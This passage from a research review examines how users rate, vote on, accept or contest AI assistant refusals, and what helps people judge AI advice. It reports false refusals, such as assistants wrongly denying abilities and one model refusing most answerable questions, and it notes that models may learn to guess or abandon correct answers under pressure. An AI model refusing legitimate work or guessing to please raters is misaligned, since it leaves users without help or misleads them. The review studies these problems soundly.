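| Refusal with an explanation | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Flat refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

The discrepancy arises because the reported interpretation leaves out the regression's separate term for whether the refusal suited the motive, which captures part of the difference between the two groups. With that term included, people minded a flat refusal about 0.7 points less when they had a harmful motive. Switching from a flat refusal to partial compliance made a much larger difference, 1.7 points for those with a harmful motive and 2.4 for the rest.

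Participants were only pretending to have these motives, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check that they stayed in the role. Some requests were so ordinary that a refusal would puzzle users whatever their motive. In one, participants asked how vaccines work, and the harmful motive was to write a speech against vaccines. Motive might matter more when the request is plainly dangerous.

### Refusals in anonymous votes

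People who bring their own requests to an assistant also dislike refusals. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read replies from two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 such comparisons, each with a single request. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with his labels 88% of the time on replies it had not seen.

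His "ethical" refusals are those based on a rule or a moral or legal concern. His "technical" ones are based on a lack of ability or information, so his figures don't distinguish an assistant that can't do something from one that doesn't know. He classified replies that gave both kinds of reason as ethical. He also counted replies that stated a reservation but still attempted the task.

| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
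|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Answer with an ethical reservation | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical reservation | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21, after adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of the replies. Expressing reservations lowered that chance much less. Like the ratings of partial compliance, this result suggests that people can tolerate a limit if they still get something useful.

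Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because users find them moralising or patronising. Zappavigna (2025) offers some support in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*. She analysed the language of chatbots' refusals and found that they tend to raise the moral stakes of the exchange, despite their apologetic openings.

But a simpler explanation for the votes is that the two kinds of refusal compete against answers of different quality. An answer chosen over an ethical refusal usually gives the voter what they asked for. If one model responds that it can't look up today's gold price and the other states a price, that price may be invented, and some voters will notice. Technical refusals would then win more often than ethical ones even if nobody felt lectured.

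The voters also wrote the requests, which makes them poor judges of whether a refusal was justified. Even so, they were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and 7% when it didn't. For requests about illegal activity, they won 15% of the time. About 70% of the ethical refusals answered requests that the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these refusals were probably unwarranted, but others may have answered harmful requests that the tool missed.

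Both ethical and technical refusals did somewhat better when they stayed closer to the subject of the request. Longer ethical refusals also did somewhat better than shorter ones, but length had no clear effect for technical refusals.

### How votes reveal preferences

Voters choose between whole replies, so researchers have to work out how much a refusal contributed to the result. The Bradley-Terry model, which predicts choices from scores, also works in the other direction. If we know how often A beats B, the gap between their scores is

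score of A − score of B = ln(share of votes for A / share of votes for B)

A discrete choice model then breaks each score into parts. In a simple version,

score of a reply = quality of the model − refusal penalty (if the reply is a refusal)

Suppose A wins 60% of votes when both models answer. The gap in quality is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When A refuses and B answers, A wins only 10%, so the gap is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The refusal lowered A's score by 2.61. If B refuses and A answers, the predicted gap is 0.41 + 2.61 = 3.02, so A should win about 95% of votes.

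With real data, researchers estimate all the qualities and penalties together by finding the values that make the observed votes most likely. They can also include other features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for the length, formatting and loading time of replies. Without such adjustments, a model that writes longer answers could receive a higher quality estimate just because voters like long answers.

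The estimated penalty doesn't show why people dislike refusals. It can also be wrong if refused requests differ from others in ways the researchers didn't account for. For example, people who ask for an offensive joke may care more about getting exactly what they asked for than people who ask for a recipe.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, allow for some of this by including the user's earlier choice between making a safe request and a risky one. Using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), they found that proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares than open-source models, but also refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. They conclude that making every model follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

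This could happen with the invented penalty of 2.61. Suppose a proprietary model beats an open-source one in 80% of votes when both answer, which is a quality gap of 1.39. If only the proprietary model refuses a risky request, the gap becomes 1.39 − 2.61 = −1.22, and it wins only about 23% of votes. If a rule makes both refuse, the penalties cancel and the proprietary model wins 80% again.

These market shares are predicted from votes on a free website, where people compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. A firm choosing an assistant for its staff also considers price, security and liability, and may see strict moderation as an advantage.

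### A false answer or no answer

An assistant that doesn't know the answer to a question may give a false one if it doesn't refuse. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how people rate refusals and false answers. In February 2026, the researchers had 599 American adults each read replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies beforehand. The researchers had checked the true answers and had the models write false answers to the same questions.

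One group saw nine true answers, nine false answers and no refusals. Two groups each saw eight true answers, eight false answers and two refusals, and another two each saw seven true answers, seven false answers and four refusals. Every refusal stated that the system was unable to answer. In each pair of groups, only one also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

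The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures for true and false answers are approximations calculated from the averages that Nahar and colleagues report.

| Reply | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| True answer | about 3.8 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, two in 18 | 1.91 |
| Refusal with a reason, four in 18 | 1.41 |
| Refusal without a reason, two in 18 | 1.23 |
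| Refusal without a reason, four in 18 | 1.24 |

In every group that received refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones by about 0.8 points out of 5. Nahar and colleagues argue that satisfaction depends partly on getting a definite answer, whether or not it seems accurate. They warn that if developers train models on such preferences, the models may learn to guess when they should decline.

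This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred falsehoods. The average accuracy rating was 3.5, which implies about 3.1 for false answers, just above the middle of the scale, so many participants must have thought a false answer was at least partly right. The satisfaction question was also about the AI's "answer", which a bare refusal doesn't contain, so a low score was almost inevitable. It would be more informative to warn people that an answer was probably wrong and then ask whether they preferred it to a refusal.

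### When an explanation stops helping

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but with frequent refusals only from 1.24 to 1.41. The second increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two increases is unlikely to be. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for refusing too often.

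Repetition may partly explain this. The assistant had only two stock reasons for refusing, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, while those who saw two read each once. A reason that appears twice in 18 questions may start to look like an excuse. Reasons written for the particular question might have kept working longer, but the experiment didn't include any.

Even the rare, explained refusals slightly lowered satisfaction. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21 in that group, compared with 3.38 in the group without refusals, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The two refusals account for nearly all of it. Replacing two replies that would have averaged 3.38 with two that average 1.91 lowers the average by 0.16, so the refusals don't seem to have reduced satisfaction with the other answers.

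The five groups did not differ measurably in how competent, trustworthy, useful and likeable they rated the system afterwards, or in whether they would use it again. People can evidently be annoyed by a refusal without thinking much less of the assistant, at least when fewer than a quarter of its replies are refusals.

Some models have refused far more often than that. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused about 57% of the questions it could have answered. We can't infer how people would judge an assistant that refuses so often from their ratings of a session with four refusals.

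### No credit for caution

An assistant that declines questions it would get wrong should be more reliable on the ones it answers. Suppose it would get 20 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it refuses 15, including 12 of those 20. It then gives 85 answers, of which 8 are wrong, so its error rate falls from 20% to about 9%. A user who understood this would trust its answers more because it refuses some questions.

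Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment thought a system that sometimes refused was no more accurate or confident in its answers than one that never refused. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't automatically see refusals as good judgement.

In this experiment, however, the participants were right not to assume that refusals made the other answers safer. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, regardless of how many questions the system refused. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice if refusals did make the other answers safer. To notice, they would probably need to find out which answers were correct.

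### People who want a definite answer

Nahar and colleagues also measured people's need for cognitive closure, a wish for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. Participants rated how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. On a five-point scale, those with a strong need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that refused. People with an average or weak need showed no clear difference in their ratings.

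People with a strong need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a weak need for closure. The people who think less of an assistant for refusing may therefore be the ones who most need its refusals. A strong need for closure was linked only to a lower opinion of the system as a whole, and didn't make individual refusals less satisfying compared with answers.

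### When a wrong answer has a cost

Nearly all of this evidence is ratings and votes from people with nothing at stake. Zheng's and Nahar's participants were online workers who earned the same whether an answer was right or wrong, and Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous and may never have used the replies they chose. A refusal only disappoints these people, since a doubtful answer would do them no harm and might be interesting.

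For a professional who can't check an answer, it is worth having only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that it is right, G the gain from a right answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. For the raters L was zero, so any answer with some chance of being right was better than a refusal. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were false. Someone who had to act on them without being able to tell which were which would have been better off with refusals as soon as a wrong answer cost more than a right one gained. If a mistake costs a lawyer nine times what a right answer saves, the answer has to be right more than 90% of the time.

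Professionals might therefore be more grateful than these raters for a refusal that saves them from a mistake. They might also resent a false refusal more, because it wastes their working time and they may know enough to see that the request was legitimate. Their ratings could be higher or lower than the public's.

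## When a refusal is accepted and when it is contested

A refusal, like other advice, can be right or wrong. It is warranted if a sound rule forbids the task or the assistant lacks the ability or knowledge to do it, and false if the assistant could and should have met the request. The user can accept the refusal by letting the request go, or contest it by disputing it or trying to get the same help anyway. The user errs by accepting a false refusal or contesting a warranted one.

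| | The user accepts | The user contests |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted refusal | Correct acceptance | Mistaken contest |
| False refusal | Mistaken acceptance | Correct contest |

Accepting an unwarranted refusal corresponds to over-reliance, because the user follows wrong advice and loses help with legitimate work. Contesting a warranted refusal corresponds to under-reliance, and a user who succeeds may get something harmful or an invented answer from an assistant that didn't know the real one.

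Switching to another tool can count as accepting a refusal or as contesting it. Someone who uses another program because the assistant can't open a spreadsheet is accepting the refusal, while someone who takes the same request to a competitor after the assistant cited a rule is contesting it.

False refusals occur in professional tasks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that assistants denied having some ability in 138 of 450 programming conversations (31%), most often when users wanted output other than text. The reasons they gave were not always correct. The rate is probably lower for programming in general, because the sample over-represents conversations in which the model did not simply write a program.

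### Responding to an alarm and relying on silence

The closest established research is on alarms, which also give advice that people may ignore. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as it stays silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this field. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent.

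Accepting a refusal is a form of compliance. Treating an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong with the request is equivalent to relying on the absence of a warning. A pharmacist does this when they assume that the assistant would have refused to discuss a dangerous dose.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two responses are separate. In the study, 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

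Students whose alarm system gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with a perfect system. The first group agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before responding. Missed failures did not slow the response to alarms.

The false alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence, although its silence was always correct. When the alarm was silent, students in that group followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

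If refusals work the same way, false ones should make people slower to accept warranted ones, and might also lower their trust in ordinary answers. The effect on trust may be weak. Nahar and colleagues found no measurable drop in people's opinion of a system that refused up to four of 18 questions, though their participants had little reason to think those refusals were false. The alarm experiment had only about eight students per group, and they could check each alarm against a gauge, while a person facing a refusal often has only the assistant's stated reason.

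### Why most refusals may be false

An assistant can be right about nearly every request and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. The assistant refuses 18 of those, and also 29 of the other 980. It has made 31 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but only 18 of its 47 refusals, or 38%, are warranted. The general formula is

share of refusals that are warranted = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

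where b is the share of requests that deserve refusal, h the share of those that the assistant refuses, and f the share of all other requests that it refuses. Here b is 2%, h is 90% and f is about 3%.

In a firm where only 2 requests in 1,000 deserve refusal, the same assistant makes about 1.8 warranted refusals and 29.5 false ones per 1,000 requests, so only about 6% of its refusals are warranted. This share is lower because the staff make fewer requests that deserve refusal, while the assistant's accuracy is unchanged.

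Better accuracy helps, but the assistant would have to be extremely accurate for 90% of its refusals to be warranted. False refusals would have to fall from 29 to 2 in the first case, and to about one in every 5,000 legitimate requests in the second.

Answers are much more reliable signals in this example. In the first case, the assistant answers 953 requests and should have refused only two of them.

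Suppose a user contests 20 of the 29 false refusals (69%) and 6 of the 18 warranted ones (33%). The 36-point difference measures how well the user told the two apart. The user handled 32 of the 47 refusals correctly, while someone who contested every refusal would have handled 29 correctly, which is nearly as good. But this count treats accepting a false refusal and contesting a warranted one as equally serious errors, which they often aren't.

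### What clinicians do with drug alerts

Hospitals have long used prescribing software that warns clinicians about possible allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. Clinicians can usually override these alerts, and they mostly do. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, reports average override rates between 46% and 96%. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Clinicians most often justified overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

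Many alerts are irrelevant, so these high override rates alone don't show that clinicians are careless. But one outpatient study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, suggests that clinicians are not very selective about which alerts they override.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77% | 92% |
| Dose for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
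| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts about equally often (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 8% of the allergy overrides inappropriate, compared with 88% of the kidney overrides. By these figures, clinicians wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. The results depend heavily on the setting and the reviewers' criteria. In an intensive-care study in the same review, 88% of kidney overrides were appropriate.

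Alerts may still be useful even when people override most of them. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with these alerts reduces medication errors. It also lists overdependence on alerts, alert fatigue and inappropriate overrides as unwanted effects.

The rates at which clinicians override drug alerts show that professionals can get into the habit of dismissing warnings, but they are a poor guide to how often people will contest refusals. A clinician who overrides an alert can prescribe the drug, while a user who disagrees with a refusal still doesn't have the help they asked for. Most drug alerts also name a specific danger that the clinician can look up in the patient's record, but a refusal may come with only a vague reason, or a wrong one. And an alert is meant to protect the patient, which is also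 the clinician's aim, whereas a refusal may be meant to protect other people from the user.

### Why doubting a refusal doesn't settle the matter

Professionals with a legitimate purpose have good reason to doubt a refusal. If they work where few people make improper requests, most refusals there are probably mistaken. They also know their own reasons for asking, which the assistant can't verify.

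An honest purpose doesn't make every refusal false, however. The request may involve a client's confidential information, or the assistant may not know the answer. And even a refusal that is probably false can be worth accepting if being wrong about it would do enough harm. Getting the answer anyway is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − w) × G > w × H

where w is the chance that the refusal is warranted, G the benefit of the answer if it is not, and H the harm the answer would do if it is.

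When 38% of refusals are warranted, pursuing the refused answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake would be less than about 1.6 times the benefit. When 6% are warranted, the limit is about 16 times the benefit. Suppose a false refusal would make a pharmacist spend 20 minutes looking up a dose elsewhere. Even with a 94% chance that the refusal is false, pursuing the assistant's answer is worthwhile only if a mistake would do less damage than about five hours of lost work. Making a patient seriously ill is far worse than that, so the pharmacist should look up the dose elsewhere. If the patient needed the drug at once and no other source were available, the benefit would be much greater, and pursuing the assistant's answer could be worthwhile.

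Users will tend to contest refusals too often if the harm the refusal is meant to prevent would fall on other people, because they notice their own lost time more than a stranger's risk. They may also accept refusals too often if contesting takes effort and the missing help hurts the client rather than them.

The formula applies to obtaining the answer, and questioning a refusal carries much less risk. Asking which rule applies, or consulting a colleague who knows the firm's policy, takes a few minutes and harms nobody. Doubt therefore usually justifies checking a refusal, even when it does not justify overriding it.

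### Two opposed predictions

The earlier findings on confidence and agreement lead to opposite predictions about an assistant that has been both confident and accommodating.

Trust in an assistant's advice may carry over to its refusals. People who take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge may also assume that a confident refusal has a good reason behind it. If so, they would probably accept refusals more readily, whether or not the refusals are warranted. For example, a lawyer who has followed the assistant's advice all morning might drop a request in the afternoon because the assistant said it was improper.

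The second is that accommodation creates an expectation of help. An assistant that has agreed with the user and done everything they asked seems to be on their side, so a refusal comes as a surprise. The user may argue, either because they think the assistant has misunderstood or because they resent the change. Zappavigna's analysis of refusals gives some reason to expect this, since it found chatbots advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". After deferring to the lawyer all morning, the assistant would suddenly be correcting the lawyer's conduct.

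Both predictions could be true, because one depends on confidence and the other on accommodation, and most assistants show some of each. They also concern partly different things, since a user may believe that a refusal is correct and still be angry about it.

### Robots that protest

*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a robot's appearance affects its ability to dissuade people from forcing it to carry out an order. Participants commanded a small robot, either humanoid or not, that protested against one of their commands. In the initial results, appearance had no significant effect on what people did or on how much agency they thought the robot had.

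Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz then asked whether the robot had to say its objection aloud, in *When Robots Object*. Their subtitle describes the result as evidence for "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest", so written objections from a chat assistant might have some influence too.

These experiments don't directly support either prediction. They varied how the robot looked or delivered its protest, but did not compare robots that had previously been more or less confident or accommodating. The robots were also in a weaker position than a chat assistant that refuses, because the operator could insist and have the command carried out. Protesting an order also differs from refusing to share knowledge. Finally, a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't prove that appearance makes no difference.

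### People who expected support

The most direct evidence for the second prediction comes from people who use assistants for mental-health support. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental-health professionals for *Beyond the Single Turn*, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Some users had come to think of the assistant as a friend or ally before it first refused them.

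One man said he had been angry because a friend was "supposed to talk to me about everything". Another participant regarded the assistant as a tool, but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help during an online quarrel. A third mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the assistant said it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what might happen to his information.

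These accounts fit the idea that an accommodating assistant makes refusals jarring. But the first man's account is also evidence that trust in an assistant can carry over to its refusals. He later decided the assistant had been right to tell him to seek help, and said that when it stops him now, he assumes it has a reason and starts to feel better. His trust seems to have made the refusal hurt at first and then made it easier to accept.

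The participant who had felt betrayed came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. Another participant switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which gave at least some guidance. One woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could recognize them. A user who doesn't notice a refusal, as can happen with partial compliance, can't decide whether to accept or contest it.

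People may also see refusals more favourably with time. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, survey participants rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.5 on average and the long-term effects at 4.1. However, they were rating written scenarios that the researchers had drawn from news reports and online discussions, which mostly described bad experiences.

Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves, and the study had no comparison group with a less supportive assistant. We therefore can't tell how much of the distress came from users' expectations and how much from not getting the help they wanted. An accountant is unlikely to feel that a refusal ends a friendship, but the reaction of the participant who saw the assistant as a tool suggests a milder form of this distress could occur at work.

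### What users do next

Chat logs record what people did, without relying on their memory as interviews do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs from 15 models in service between 2023 and 2025, and analyzed requests that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. The study compared conversations that began with nearly identical requests, some refused and some answered, so that differences in what users did next would come mainly from the refusal.

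Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would have exaggerated the loss, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Adjusting for this difference shrank the gap for one model from 21 points to 3.

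The table shows what users did when they wrote again, leaving out blank messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, rephrased or refined the request | 58% | 83% |
| Escalated the pressure on the model | 20% | 7% |
| Changed the subject | 10% | 8% |
| Complained | 8% | 1% |
| Something else | 4% | 2% |

Users follow up on the same request even more often after an answer than after a refusal, so the clearest signs that they are contesting a refusal are the larger shares of escalation and complaint. The table covers only a small share of refusals, because users usually left after one. Kireyev's counts add up to 22,242 refusals, and users wrote again after 3,046 of them, or about 14%. They visibly repeated or escalated the request after roughly 9% of all refusals.

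Many of the users who left after a refusal would have left even if they had received an answer. The drop in the share of users who continued was largest for the first version of GPT-4. Kireyev's figures imply that about 17% of that model's users continued after a refusal, compared with about 34% who would have continued after an answer.

These figures give little support to either prediction. A user who left may have accepted the refusal, given up in irritation or gone to another tool, and the logs don't show which. They also don't show which refusals were warranted, so we can't sort the responses into the four outcomes. Kireyev did not measure how confident or accommodating each model had been. The users were largely enthusiasts and testers, who may have been more interested in a model's limits than someone with a deadline.

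There is one weak sign that expectations matter. If refusals put people off because they are unexpected, the effect should fade as people get used to them. Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the loss fell from 17 points to 13 and then to 10. But the margins of error overlap, and the models' refusals and the people using them may also have changed.

The effect also varied between groups of users of the same model. A refusal from GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain riskier requests. A firm therefore can't predict how its staff will respond to refusals just from knowing which model they use.

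### Whether giving way teaches persistence

A third hypothesis is that users learn to argue with refusals because assistants have given in before. If asking again takes one minute and a successful request saves 20, another attempt is worthwhile when it has more than a 5% chance of success. Someone who has seen an assistant abandon its position under pressure several times may reasonably put the chance well above that.

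Users learn when to contest refusals from what makes the assistant reverse them. They learn to object when they have a case if the assistant reverses false refusals for good reasons and keeps warranted ones. But if insistence alone works, they learn to insist whether or not they have a case, and refusals come to seem more negotiable.

The first step in this argument has some support, because models in tests give up correct answers under repeated pressure. Those tests mostly involved facts and opinions, however, and an assistant might stick to a refusal more firmly than to a factual answer. The later steps, in which users notice the pattern and then apply it to refusals, are untested.

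One group in Kireyev's logs seems to fit the hypothesis. Among people using a version of GPT-3.5, refusals did not measurably reduce the chance of another message, and the best estimate was an increase of 8 points (margin of error: -6 to +22). Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who treated a refusal as an obstacle. But the analysis doesn't show how they became persistent. They may have learned it from assistants that gave way, or arrived determined to test the model.

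Logs that identify returning users could help separate these explanations. Researchers could check whether users were more likely to object to the next refusal after a successful objection than they had been before it. The comparison would be imperfect because users' requests may also change over time.

### An experiment that would separate them

Testing the two main predictions requires varying the assistant's confidence and accommodation independently before it refuses anything. An older robot study by Christoph Bartneck, described in a report by KAZU (2013), offers a useful model. People played a game alongside a talking robot cat, and Bartneck separately varied whether the cat was intelligent and helpful and whether its manner was agreeable. The agreeable cat asked whether it could possibly make a suggestion, while the other announced that it was its turn and gave an order. At the end,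 a scientist told each participant to switch the robot off, so the experiment tested obedience to a person rather than acceptance of a machine's refusal.

A version for chat assistants could vary how confident the assistant sounds and how readily it agrees during an hour of ordinary work, then have it refuse two requests, with one refusal warranted and the other false. If trust from the earlier work carries over to refusals, people should contest the confident assistant's refusals less often, including the false one. If an agreeable assistant leads people to expect help, they should contest its refusals more often, including the warranted one. Either result could leave people no better at telling the two refusals apart, so the researchers would have to report each kind separately. They would also need to record what people did after leaving the conversation, which the public logs don't include.

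## What helps people judge advice and refusals better

A remedy for over-reliance improves judgement only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Researchers have tested several such remedies, with mixed results. Nearly all the proposals for helping people judge refusals are still untested.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in a follow-up to their trial of planted errors, which they posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number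 and a red, orange or green light.

The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true gain could be barely noticeable, or about as large as the 14-point difference between good and faulty advice in the earlier trial. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each of them.

According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, the software rates the recommendation by averaging confidence figures from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three figures are 100%, and orange in between.

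If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, and the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 45% average about 82%, so the light is orange, even though one model rated the recommendation as probably wrong. Averaging can hide a single low rating that is correct. Showing the three ratings separately would avoid this, but physicians would have more to read.

The 7.6 points combine all six cases, so they don't show how physicians did when the light was misleading. A light that misses many errors could leave physicians catching fewer than they would without it. Suppose 20 recommendations are wrong, and physicians without a light catch 8 of them. With a light, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest, because they relax when they see no warning. If the light marks 15 errors, they catch 13 in all (12 marked and 1 unmarked). If it marks only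 5, they catch 7 (4 marked and 3 unmarked), one fewer than without the light.

The trial may have made the rating look more reliable than it would be in practice, because GPT-5.1 both wrote the recommendations and helped to rate them. It could easily flag an error that the researchers had planted, since the altered text would conflict with its own assessment of the case. It would be less likely to flag its own mistakes, which the other two models might share. A trial using errors that GPT-5.1 made itself would be a harder test.

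The light shifts some of the physician's deference to other machines. A red light offers no alternative diagnosis, so the physician still has to work one out. A green light doesn't prompt further thought, much like the silent monitor in Skitka's flight simulator, which led people to miss events they would otherwise have noticed. To measure this effect, researchers would need to pair some wrong recommendations with green lights and some right ones with red. They would also need to test the two cues separately, because this trial can't show which one helped.

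### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other remedies interrupt people before they accept an answer, without giving them more information. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

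Some participants saw the AI system's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient. The last row is an estimate based on the first two rows.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
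|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI system was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

With the forcing designs, participants followed 48% of the wrong suggestions instead of 64%, but they still did far worse on those questions than people without AI. They also seem to have rejected more right suggestions, and because right suggestions were three times as common, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. If the assistant were wrong only 5% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. Forcing designs are therefore most useful where the assistant is often wrong.

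Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, in which lower trust and liking went with better performance when the AI system was wrong. People who distrust a system are less likely to follow it, so the correlation doesn't show that the forcing designs annoyed them. Average ratings differed little. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without, a difference that could be chance. However, they found the forcing designs more complex. Employees who face the same delay every day might object more than people in a 15-minute experiment.

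The benefit may also depend on how much people enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI system was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of participants who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier task of finding the right ingredient.

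Only one of the three designs made people decide first, and the three did not differ measurably. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested deciding first more directly, with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

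When the advice was misleading, deciding before seeing it nearly doubled the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (an odds ratio of 1.91). If 40% of those who saw the advice first got a question right, about 56% of those who decided first would do so. When the advice was good, the odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so the difference could be chance. If 80% of those who saw good advice first were right, anywhere from about 71% to 82% of those who decided first could be. Yan acknowledges that the study was not designed to rule out a loss from deciding first when the advice is good.

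Forcing designs did not help in other studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, where the advice was usually good, physicians who decided first did no better than those who saw the AI analysis first.

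In that trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI system also appeared to draw on physicians' first answers, although its instructions were to finish its own analysis before considering them. The user should therefore write down a first answer where the assistant can't read it. This takes a minute or two and keeps the assistant's answer independent of the user's.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations helped participants spot bad reasoning in the maze experiments, where people could quickly check the AI system's path. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on harder material. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions.

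On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding an explanation made no measurable difference (88%). On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations of the system's preferred answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong.

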